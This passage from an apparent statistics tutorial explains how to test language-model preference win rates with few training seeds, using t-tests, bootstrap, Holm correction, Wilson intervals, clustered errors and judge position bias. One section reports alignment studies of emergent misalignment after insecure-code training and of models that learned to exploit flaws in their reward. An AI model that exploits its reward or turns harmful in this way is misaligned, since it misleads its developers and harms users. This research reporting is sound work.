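Statisticians disagree about how useful such calculations are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use them himself because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original article recommends them both before and after data collection. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test against a minimum effect, as in the earlier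 test against 55%. Against a minimum of 52%, the main invented example just misses significance, with a $t$ of 2.89 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.051. This is a better test of whether a lead matters, but with few runs the significant estimates would still be too high on average.

### An accidentally small SD

Suppose three invented runs on the same 200 prompts give rates of 51%, 51.5% and 52%. The mean is only 1.5 points above chance, but the SD is 0.5 points, so

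$$t = \frac{1.5}{0.5/\sqrt3} = 5.2$$

and the one-tailed p-value is 0.018. This is stronger evidence, by the t-test, than the rates of 54%, 57% and 60% provide.

The middle run had 103 wins in 200 comparisons. A fair coin tossed 200 times gives at least 103 heads 36% of the time. Even if the team wrongly treated all 600 verdicts as independent, which usually makes results look too certain, 309 wins would still give a p-value of 0.24.

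The small SD may be luck. If each run were 200 independent coin tosses, its rate would have an SD of 3.5 points, and three such rates would have an SD of 0.5 or less only about 2% of the time. But the runs use the same prompts, so the three models may also agree because training made them nearly identical. In that case the t-test may correctly show that the method wins slightly more than half the time on these 200 prompts. It doesn't show that the method would do so on another 200, because the SD doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts. An SD well below the coin-toss value is a reason to look at the individual verdicts before trusting $t$.

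### Bootstrap and sign-flip tests

Researchers who doubt that their rates follow a bell curve often use tests that don't assume one, but these tests have their own problems with only three runs.

A bootstrap treats the observed runs as the whole population. It draws $n$ runs at random, allowing repeats, calculates their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those means form the confidence interval. With rates of 54%, 57% and 60%, there are 27 equally likely draws. The lowest possible mean, 54%, comes from drawing the first run three times, which has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest rate to the highest, here from 54% to 60%. It excludes 50% whenever all three runs fall on the same side of 50%. If the method makes no difference and each run is equally likely to land above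 or below 50%, this happens 25% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval has a false positive rate of 25%.

A sign-flip test assumes that, if the true rate is 50%, a run is as likely to land a given distance above 50% as the same distance below. The three invented rates are 4, 7 and 10 points above. Under this assumption, each deviation could equally well have been negative, which gives eight equally likely combinations, with totals of 21, 13, 7, 1, −1, −7, −13 and −21. Only one of these is as high as the observed total of 21, so the one-tailed p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Three runs can't give a lower p-value, and even rates of 90%, 95% and 99% would give 0.125. With $n$ runs, the smallest possible one-tailed p-value is $1/2^n$, so significance at the 5% level requires at least five runs (0.031), or six in a two-tailed test.

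The t-test gives a p-value of 0.028 for the same three rates because it also assumes that the rates are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to check that assumption. The sign-flip test doesn't assume normality, and its smallest possible p-value with three runs is much higher, so much of the t-test's evidence depends on that assumption.

### What reinforcement learning learned about seeds

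Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding successful actions, faced this problem in the late 2010s. Colas and colleagues noted in their 2018 tutorial that every paper in an earlier review of the field used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers averaged only their best runs.

Their false positive with a p-value of 0.031 came from a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah. They ran one algorithm with five seeds, ran it again with five others and compared the two groups as if they were different methods. The bootstrap interval for the difference in reward, 259 to 1,564, also excluded zero. To measure how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap reported a difference about 10% of the time. Welch's test had a false positive rate slightly above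 its nominal 5%.

A test with five seeds can also miss a real difference. In another comparison, between two ways of adding random variation to the same algorithm, Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1 with five seeds per version and 0.0037 with ten. Colas and colleagues had calculated from the five-seed results that a test with that many seeds would miss such a difference 51% of the time.

In 2019, Colas and colleagues simulated several tests on normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. They advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs per group and permutation tests with fewer than ten, because both gave too many false positives. They prefer Welch's test and suggest a 1% significance level when the scores may not be normal. The table gives their recommended number of seeds for 80% power and the power of Welch's test with small groups of normally distributed scores. The last column,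 which isn't from their paper, gives the approximate number of runs for a two-tailed t-test against a fixed 50%. This test needs fewer runs because only one mean is uncertain.

| True difference | Recommended seeds per method | Power with 3 per method | Power with 5 per method | Runs needed against a fixed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 100 | 5% | 9% | 34 |
| 1 SD | 20 | 12% | 27% | 10 |
| 2 SDs | 5 to 10 | 37% | 77% | 5 |

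The recommended numbers of seeds are rounded up to the next size tested in the simulation. For a difference of 0.5 SD, 50 seeds gave 69% power and 100 gave 94%, so the exact requirement is between 50 and 100. Colas and colleagues also suggest a pilot study of 20 runs to estimate the SD, which is more runs than most alignment teams train in total.

### Choosing which runs to report

Every calculation so far assumes that the team reports all its runs. If a method makes no difference and its rates have an SD of 4 points, the best of three runs averages 53.4% and exceeds 50% seven times in eight. The best of sixteen averages about 57%.

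*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) documents such a case in a competition entry for detecting hallucinations. With seed 42, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the team trained on more examples, and the team submitted the model trained on 2,600. It then repeated the training at all four data sizes with three new seeds. The average error across the new seeds was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size, a difference of one test item. The submitted model had the lowest error of all sixteen runs, but the three new models trained on 2,600 examples averaged 4.07%.

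A team may still want to release its best model, and a model that scores well on one test can also score well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how many images each classifier could provably label correctly despite small changes to them. For handwritten digits, the scores on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.97 across seeds. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so many of the models that scored best on the first test set were just lucky. A team that selects its best model therefore has to score it again on new prompts, and the new score still applies only to that model, not to the training method.

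Dropping bad runs has a similar effect. In an invented example, four runs score 53%, 54%, 55% and 44%, for a mean of 51.5% and a one-tailed p-value of 0.30. If the team decides that the last run "failed" and leaves it out, the mean rises to 54% and the p-value falls to 0.01. Excluding a run is reasonable if the reason is unrelated to its score, such as a power cut, and the team would have excluded a high-scoring run for the same reason. The team should then state in the paper how many runs it excluded and why.

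Teams can also go wrong by adding runs after seeing a result. Suppose a team trains three models, finds a p-value above 0.05, trains a fourth and tests again. Each test has a false positive rate of 5%, but the team now has two chances at a false positive, so the overall rate is about 7.5% for a one-tailed test with normal data. If the team is also willing to add a fifth model and test again, the rate is about 9%. With no limit on added runs, it would eventually get a significant result even for a method that has no effect.

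A team avoids this by fixing the number of runs in advance. To allow for one extension, it can test at the 2.5% level both times, which keeps the total false-positive rate at or below 5%. It can also treat the early runs as a pilot and test only the new ones. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, a variant chosen on five seeds lost to the baseline in all five new pairs and won only three of the ten pairs overall. Testing the new pairs separately made the reversal obvious.

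### Several baselines and the Holm correction

A paper that compares its model with five baselines has five chances of a false positive. If the tests are independent and the model is no better than any baseline, the probability of at least one significant result is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 0.23$$

The chance of at least one false positive is 40% with ten independent tests at the 5% level, and 64% with twenty. Tests that use the same three trained models aren't independent, so the exact probability differs, but for five tests it cannot exceed $5 \times 5\% = 25\%$. The Bonferroni correction is based on this limit and sets the significance threshold for each of the five tests at $0.05/5 = 0.01$.

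Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. With five p-values, for example, the team sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/5$, the next with $0.05/4$, and so on. The team stops at the first p-value above its limit and declares that comparison and all later ones non-significant.

| Baseline | p-value | Limit | Decision | Holm-corrected p |
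|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Significant | 0.020 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Significant | 0.044 |
| C | 0.018 | 0.0167 | Not significant, stop | 0.054 |
| D | 0.021 | 0.0250 | Not significant | 0.054 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.0500 | Not significant | 0.200 |

Baseline D's p-value is below its own limit, but the procedure stopped at C. The corrected p-values follow the same steps as in the REALGUARD example, except that the multipliers start at 5. For D, $2 \times 0.021 = 0.042$ is lower than C's 0.054, so D also gets 0.054. Four results would be significant without correction, while under Bonferroni only A would be.

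To see why this works, suppose $k$ of the baselines are truly as good as the model. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least $k$ comparisons remain, so the limit is at most $0.05/k$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their $k$ p-values to be no more than $0.05/k$. The probability of that is at most $k \times 0.05/k = 5\%$, whether or not the tests are independent.

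Few results from three runs stay significant after the correction. The main invented example has a one-tailed p-value of 0.028, and adding a second baseline with a higher p-value would raise it to 0.056. With five baselines, the smallest p-value must be 0.01 or less, which requires a mean lead of four SDs.

A team needs to correct for multiple comparisons if it highlights whichever of the five baselines it happened to beat. The correction is unnecessary if the team claims to beat all five, because every test must then succeed, just as both tests must succeed to show equivalence.

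### Alignment results that changed with more seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, each with two seeds. A language model scored the answers to 240 prompts for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10.

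With one seed, five of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code. With the other seed, only two were, and Schreiber and Goldstein count only these two as consistent cases. The difference between secure and insecure training for the other three models was:

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 (significant) |
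| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 (significant) |

All six differences point in the same direction. If each test had 50% power, a real effect would be significant with exactly one of the two seeds half the time. These three models may therefore also become misaligned fairly regularly, but two seeds are too few to tell.

In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own answers, one method produced a net gain with one seed and net losses with two others. The method trains the model on the answer it gives most often. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems it couldn't solve before and lost the ability to solve 11, a net gain of 9. The next two seeds had net losses of 10 and 6. Another method, STaR, which trains the model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer, had a net gain with all three seeds. The paper reports the range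 instead of a pooled p-value, on the grounds that three seeds are too few to justify pooling. A similar reversal occurred outside alignment in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), where a design that won with seed 42 lost with both other seeds.

Training can also be unreliable even when its average effect is large. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to answer more consistently. In models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward, the most effective method reduced misaligned behaviour by an average of 27.7 points, but the SD was 28.6 points and misalignment rose in roughly 20% of runs. If future runs varied as much, a one-tailed test on three of them would fail to detect the average reduction 69% of the time. The paper favours reporting how often the runs agree on the direction, which is also more useful to a developer judging the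 risk of a single training run.

### When training is too expensive to repeat

The usual objection to training a large model 20 times is the cost. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, gives the cost of fine-tuning as the reason comparisons across several seeds are rare, and uses three seeds itself. Cost is a good reason to run few seeds, but it doesn't make their results more precise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose Greek models varied so much between seeds, compare repeated training to measuring one object twice to find out how precise the ruler is.

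A few runs are enough when the effect is much larger than the spread between runs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a new version of DPO beat standard DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points on benchmarks over three seeds, with SDs of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Even the smallest gain and the largest SD give a $t$ of 9.6 in Welch's test and a two-tailed p-value below 0.001.

Some effects are so large that a test adds little. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, instructed a model to favour a particular person or animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers. When the favoured person was Trump, the second model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a model trained on ordinary number sequences.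 They ran five seeds for each preference but trained all five on the same 10,000 sequences, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the result would change with a newly generated set.

A few runs can also show the direction of an effect without measuring its size precisely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models with each recipe. In the most variable case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, but harmfulness rose well above the original model's in every case. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of five rises out of five would be 0.031.

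A few good runs can't show that a method is safe, although one bad run proves that it can fail. If a method fails with probability $q$, three independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-q)^3$. This is 5% when $q$ is 63%, so three successes are compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. Five runs all succeed with the same 5% probability when $q$ is 45%.

When more training runs are too expensive, a team can often still add prompts. With the invented variances from the section on repeated runs (2 for training and 1,400 for the residual), going from 200 to 800 prompts lowers the expected SD between runs from 3 to 1.9 points. For a true lead of 4 points on the prompts used, this raises the power of a one-tailed test on three runs from 46% to 73%. The gain is largest when most of the spread comes from the residual. If different seeds produce very different models, extra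 prompts measure those differences more precisely but don't reduce them.

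## Tests that use the individual comparisons

A t-test on run-level rates reduces the 600 verdicts in the invented example to three numbers. Other tests use the individual verdicts, and they are the only option for a team that has trained just one model. These tests use far more data, but the results of most of them apply only to the particular models the team trained.

### The binomial test and the Wilson interval

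The binomial test treats each verdict as an independent toss of a fair coin. For $W$ wins in $N$ comparisons without ties, the one-tailed p-value is the probability of at least $W$ heads:

$$p = \sum_{k=W}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{N}$$

The two-tailed p-value is twice the smaller tail probability. Researchers usually call this a sign test when they drop ties and compare wins with losses.

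The second invented run won 114 of 200 comparisons, which gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.028 and a two-tailed value of 0.056. (The t-test on all three runs happened to give the same two values.) Pooling the three runs gives 342 wins in 600 comparisons and a two-tailed p-value of 0.0007.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed rate $\hat r$, where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. The standard error comes from $p$ itself, so the condition is $|\hat r - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Solving it for $p$ gives the two limits:

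$$\frac{\hat r + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

For 342 wins in 600, the interval runs from 53.0% to 60.9%.

The simpler textbook interval is $\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/N}$. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal curve. After 20 wins in 20 comparisons, this interval has zero width, as if the rate were known exactly, while the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%.

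Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the simulation with five seeds. With 100 questions, the CLT-based 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals that initially treat all accuracies as equally likely, both of which came close to 95%.

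The simple interval is least accurate near 0% and 100%, but few preference rates are that extreme. For 114 wins in 200, it runs from 50.1% to 63.9%, while the Wilson interval runs from 50.1% to 63.7%. For most preference rates, whether the verdicts are independent matters much more than which of these intervals is used.

### Between 200 and 600 observations

The pooled interval assumes 600 independent verdicts, but the three invented models answered the same 200 prompts. If the models always received the same verdict on a prompt, the second and third runs would add no information. The 57% rate would then come from 200 independent observations, and the interval would widen to between 50.1% and 63.7%.

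The truth lies between these cases. Some prompts suit all three models, so their verdicts tend to agree, but each model writes its own answers, so they don't always agree. If verdicts from different runs on the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the 600 verdicts are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{600}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent ones. The invented variances from the section on repeated runs imply a correlation of 0.43, which makes the 600 verdicts worth about 323. The interval is then 51.5% to 62.3%.

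None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs, because the formula uses only the total number of wins and the number of comparisons. Suppose the three runs had won 80, 114 and 148 comparisons, or 40%, 57% and 74%. The total would still be 342, so the pooled interval would still be 53.0% to 60.9%, even though one of the three models clearly lost. The t-test on these run-level rates gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.27.

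### Averaging each prompt over the runs

A team can avoid guessing the correlation by first averaging the verdicts on each prompt, then calculating the standard error from the 200 averages. Suppose the invented verdicts break down as follows:

| Runs that won on the prompt | Average for the prompt | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 45 |
| 1 of 3 | 33.3% | 38 |
| 2 of 3 | 66.7% | 47 |
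| 3 of 3 | 100% | 70 |

These counts add up to 342 wins. With $\bar y_j$ as the average for prompt $j$ and $m = 200$ prompts,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{prompts}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\bar y_j - \bar r)^2} = 2.75 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval is 51.6% to 62.4%, and the two-tailed p-value is 0.012. This method treats the three trained models as fixed. If one model is better than the others on every prompt, it raises all 200 averages by the same amount and doesn't affect their spread. The result therefore supports the claim that these three models, on average, beat the baseline on prompts of this kind.

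*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same step when a model answers each question several times. Repeated answers reduce noise only up to a point, because they don't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In the paper's example, where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds.

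The other part of Miller's advice concerns pairing. A preference verdict already compares two answers to the same prompt, so pairing is built in. It becomes a separate step when a team compares two preference rates, such as those of two methods against the same baseline. The team then subtracts one method's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error from the differences. If both sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.)

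Wang (2025) separated the noise caused by the choice of questions from the noise in the models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Wang showed paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

### Related prompts

Prompts can also depend on each other. A team might write 50 scenarios and turn each into four prompts, so a model that handles one scenario well tends to win on all four. The remedy is to treat each scenario as a cluster. With $s_{i,c}$ as the score on prompt $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ as the mean score and $m$ as the total number of prompts, the clustered standard error is

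$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster and then squares the total, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other, while unrelated ones tend to cancel. Treating the three verdicts on each prompt as a cluster gives almost exactly the same standard error as averaging them.

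Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | What forms a cluster | Clustered SE | Ordinary SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, attributes Miller's threefold increase in standard error to repeated answers to the same question. But Miller measured it on related questions from DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

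If the 200 prompts in the invented example came from 50 scenarios, and the prompt averages within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 2.75 to 3.79 points and the two-tailed p-value from 0.012 to 0.07. The number of scenarios limits the precision, so writing more prompts about the same 50 would improve it little. Clustered standard errors also require a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered CLT intervals contained the true value too rarely when the dataset was small.

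*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. A nominal 5% test that used such standard errors would have a false positive rate of roughly 24–43%.

### Allowing for new prompts and new runs

To claim that a training method wins on prompts of a certain kind, a team has to allow for variation between runs and between prompts. When every model answers every prompt, it can combine the two standard errors:

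$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{both}} = \text{SE}^2_{\text{runs}} + \text{SE}^2_{\text{prompts}} - \text{SE}^2_{\text{residual}}$$

The last term is there because the other two both include the residual. To estimate it, the team takes each verdict, subtracts the run's rate and the prompt's average, and adds the overall mean. It squares the 600 results, adds them up and divides by $(3-1)(200-1) = 398$ to get the residual variance. Dividing that by 600 gives $\text{SE}^2_{\text{residual}}$. In squared percentage points, the invented example gives

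$$3.00 + 7.57 - 2.36 = 8.21, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{both}} = 2.87 \text{ points}$$

Two-way resampling also estimates the standard error, using simulation. The program draws 200 prompts and three runs, each at random with replacement, and averages the verdicts for every combination of a drawn prompt and a drawn run. It repeats the whole process thousands of times, and the SD of the resulting averages is the estimated standard error. Drawing from the 600 verdicts individually would repeat the error of pooling, and drawing only whole prompts would hold the three models fixed.

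With the invented verdicts, two-way resampling gives a standard error of 3.33 points instead of 2.87. It counts the residual more than once, which makes the result too large, but it also understates the variation between runs by a third because there are only three runs. As with the ordinary bootstrap, repeating the resampling thousands of times doesn't make up for having so few runs.

A mixed-effects model estimates all the sources of variation together. For wins and losses, the usual version describes the log-odds of a win for run $i$ on prompt $j$:

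$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{win})}{1-\Pr(\text{win})} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

The run effects $u_i$ and the prompt effects $v_j$ come from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the software estimates their standard deviations (SDs). A test of $\beta = 0$ is a test of whether the preference rate is 50%. However, $\beta$ describes a typical run on a typical prompt, so converting it directly to a percentage overstates how far the preference rate is from 50%. For example, if the typical prompt has a 60% chance of a win and prompt effects have an SD of 1.5, the average over all prompts is between 57% and 58%.

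*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a mixed model and Miller's clustered formula account for the same dependence if scores are equally correlated within every cluster. If some clusters contain near-duplicates and others don't, the mixed model uses one compromise correlation for all of them, while Miller's formula takes the correlations directly from the data. A large difference between the two results can therefore indicate that the correlation varies between clusters.

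### Too few runs for a run effect

A linear mixed model, which models the scores directly instead of log-odds, splits the variance of the invented verdicts into 1.9 squared points for training, 1,043 for prompts and 1,415 for the residual. The training estimate comes from only three runs, compared with 200 prompts for the prompt estimate. Given the uncertainty in the runs' SD, the true training variance could be anything from zero to about 350.

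The estimated training variance can also be zero. This happens when the run-level rates are closer together than the residual variance alone would be expected to make them. With the invented variances, it would happen in about 54% of three-run experiments, even though the true training variance isn't zero. The software then treats the three trained models as interchangeable, and the interval reflects little more than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

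The p-value depends heavily on how the software handles uncertainty in the training variance. The mean is 7 points above chance and the combined standard error is 2.87, so $t = 2.44$. Satterthwaite's approximation, a common way to combine variances estimated from different amounts of data, gives 14 degrees of freedom and a two-tailed p-value of 0.03. Using only the 2 degrees of freedom from the three runs is more cautious and gives 0.13. The lower value relies on the training variance being as small as the three runs suggest. With so few runs, it is safer to report the result for these three models on new prompts separately from the t-test across runs.

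### A fixed benchmark or prompts like these

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all questions of that kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-3 in February 2026.

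The team tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with mixed-effects models. The usual standard error, the SD of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from the choice of questions, which is fixed in that case. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider range of questions. Mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, but they need more assumptions about the data.

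The NIST report also shows that models' answers can vary in different ways even when average scores are similar. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about simple tables, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. When judging whether arguments were valid, they answered each question less consistently, but their accuracy varied less from question to question. Extra questions would therefore help more with estimating generalised accuracy on the first set, and repeated answers would help more on the second.

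The study measured the accuracy of finished models, so it did not have to account for variation between training runs. For a preference rate measured over several seeds, the t-test across runs treats the prompts as a fixed benchmark, while the two-way methods are meant to generalize to new prompts as well as new runs.

### Three published choices

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, trained a model for spoken conversation and compared its replies with those of the original model. Three people judged each pair of replies. The team took the majority vote, recorded a tie if there was none, dropped the ties and ran a two-sided sign test. The main text gives 80 items and the appendix 40, but the reported percentages fit only 80. For overall preference, they correspond to 55 wins, 11 ties and 14 losses. The test on the 69 decided items gives a p-value below one in a million.

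In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used language models to find themes in interviews with parents of children with a heart condition. GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of outputs for each experimental condition. The researchers used one-sided binomial tests with Holm's correction, but also required an observed win rate above 70% before claiming a reliable gain. They chose 70% because they calculated that a test on 100 pairs would detect a true rate of 70% with 95% power.

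That reasoning is wrong because the true rate is not the same as the observed one. Without the correction, 59 wins in 100 are significant, and a true rate of about 67% is enough for 95% power. A method with a true rate of exactly 70% will exceed 70% in the sample slightly less than half the time, so the extra requirement misses most of the gains the test was designed to detect. The 100 pairs also come from interviews with only nine focus groups, so the test can't show how the method would perform on other interviews.

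*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) compares a model given written instructions derived from 20 preference pairs with a model trained by DPO on about 1,000 pairs. It uses up to 100 prompts from each of seven datasets and reports Wilson intervals. On general requests for help, the model with instructions won 58% of comparisons, with an interval of 48% to 67%. The main results table marks this as the only interval that includes 50%, but the appendix lists three more, all from comparisons with the unmodified model.

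Each of these intervals describes one DPO model and one set of instructions per dataset. The intervals against DPO are also somewhat optimistic, because the team tried three language models for writing the instructions and reported the one with the highest win rate against DPO on each dataset.

### What dropping ties does to the claim

Dropping ties instead of counting each as half a win never moves a preference rate across 50%, so a sign test without ties still tests the same null hypothesis. But dropping ties exaggerates the lead. For WavAlign, the preference rate is 80% without ties and 76% with half credit for ties.

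Suppose a new model has 65 wins, 35 losses and 900 ties. The sign test gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.004, but the judge saw a difference in only one comparison in ten, and the preference rate is 51.5%. Reporting only that the new model "wins 65% of the time" would be misleading. A team that drops ties should limit its claim to comparisons where the judge had a preference, and report how many there were.

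Missing verdicts are more serious than ties. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, the judge gave no usable verdict on about 70% of the psychotherapy comparisons, perhaps because the content was sensitive. The reported win rate of 71% against DPO fits 22 wins and 9 losses, which leaves 69 of the 100 prompts without a result. The rate on all 100 could be as low as 22%, if the missing results were all losses, or as high as 91%, if they were all wins. The Wilson interval of 53% to 84% doesn't account for the missing verdicts. The researchers call the psychotherapy results suggestive.

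### When trusted verdicts are scarce

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add cheaper data to a small, trusted sample. A team could use it to supplement 100 human verdicts with thousands from a language model. The team would claim an improvement if the human verdicts alone were significant at the 5% level, or if they were significant at a looser level, such as 7%, and the combined data were significant at 5%.

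For example, 58 wins in 100 human verdicts give a one-tailed p-value of 0.067, so the decision would depend on the combined data. Even if the language model's verdicts are misleading, the false positive rate stays at or below 7% as long as the test on the human verdicts is valid, which requires those verdicts to be independent. The result applies only to the models that the team compared.

### Matching the test to the claim

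All the tests below hold the judge fixed, and the first four also hold the baseline fixed. The results come from the invented example.

| Claim | Suitable test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| This one model wins on prompts of this kind | Binomial test and Wilson interval with one verdict per prompt, or clustered errors if prompts are related | 50.1% to 63.7% (second run) |
| These three models win on average on prompts of this kind | Average each prompt over the runs, then a t-test across prompts or clusters | 51.6% to 62.4% |
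| The training method wins on these exact prompts | t-test on run-level rates | 49.5% to 64.5% |
| The training method wins on prompts of this kind | Two-way standard error or mixed-effects model, preferably with many more than three runs | 50.9% to 63.1% with 14 degrees of freedom, 44.7% to 69.3% with 2 |
| The judge prefers this model more often than the other when it has a preference | Sign test without ties, with the number of ties reported | Not applicable, as there are no ties |
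| One trained model has a higher rate than another against the same baseline | Differences between their scores on each prompt, with clustered errors if prompts are related | Not applicable |
| One training method beats another on these exact prompts | Several runs of each method, then Welch's test, or a paired test if runs share random variation | −1.3 to 15.3 points (difference between the methods, with the retrained baselines) |

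## When 50% is not the chance level

Comparing a preference rate with 50% makes sense only if the judge would split its verdicts evenly between two equally good models. Many language-model judges tend to pick the answer shown first, the longer answer or the one closest to their own style. If such a bias favours the tested model, the chance level is above 50%, and a test against 50% can't distinguish the bias from an improvement.

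### An invented judge that favours the first answer

Suppose training changed nothing, so the tested models are exactly as good as the baseline. The team always shows the tested model's answer first, and between equally good answers the judge picks the first one 55% of the time. Three training runs win 106, 110 and 114 of 200 comparisons, or 53%, 55% and 57%. The mean is 55% and the SD is 2 points, so

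$$t = \frac{55 - 50}{2/\sqrt{3}} = 4.33$$

and the two-tailed p-value is 0.049. The test correctly rejects a long-run rate of 50%, because the long-run rate is 55%. But the extra 5 points come from the order of the answers, and a paper that claimed an improvement would be wrong.

The habit adds the same 5 points to every run, so it doesn't show up in the SD. Extra runs make the test more likely to give a false positive. The t-test uses only the rates, so the earlier power figures for a real lead of 5 points also apply here. With a true SD of 4 points, a one-tailed test wrongly shows an improvement in 42% of experiments with three runs and 98% with ten. Extra prompts have the same effect. By Lee's formula, about 1,050 independent verdicts give a 90% chance of a significant result from the habit alone.

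*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) shows the same pattern for another kind of bias. In one set of simulations, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality, but quality varied more within one group. Based on a simple average of the judge's results, each group should have won half the time. The more variable group won in 83% of simulations with 30 batches of judgments and in 98% with 150.

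A team that knew the chance level was 55% could test against 55% instead of 50%. The result in the main invented example would then no longer be significant, since the earlier test against 55% gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.18. In practice, the team has to remove the bias or estimate it.

### Judging both orders

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared 12 systems with one fixed baseline on 24 prompts. Four judges saw every pair in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. For two equal models, that means winning about 54% of the time in first place and 46% in second, so the invented judge is realistic. The gap also varied between systems, with an SD of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so two systems whose answers always come first can benefit by different amounts.

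Judges also differ in how often they prefer the first answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred it on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 (p = 0.458). With only 29 questions tested, GPT-4.1-mini could still have a substantial bias toward the first answer.

The usual remedy, as in *LaoBench*, is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If the judge picks the first of two interchangeable answers with probability $q$, the tested model wins with probability $q$ in first place and $1-q$ in second, and the average is

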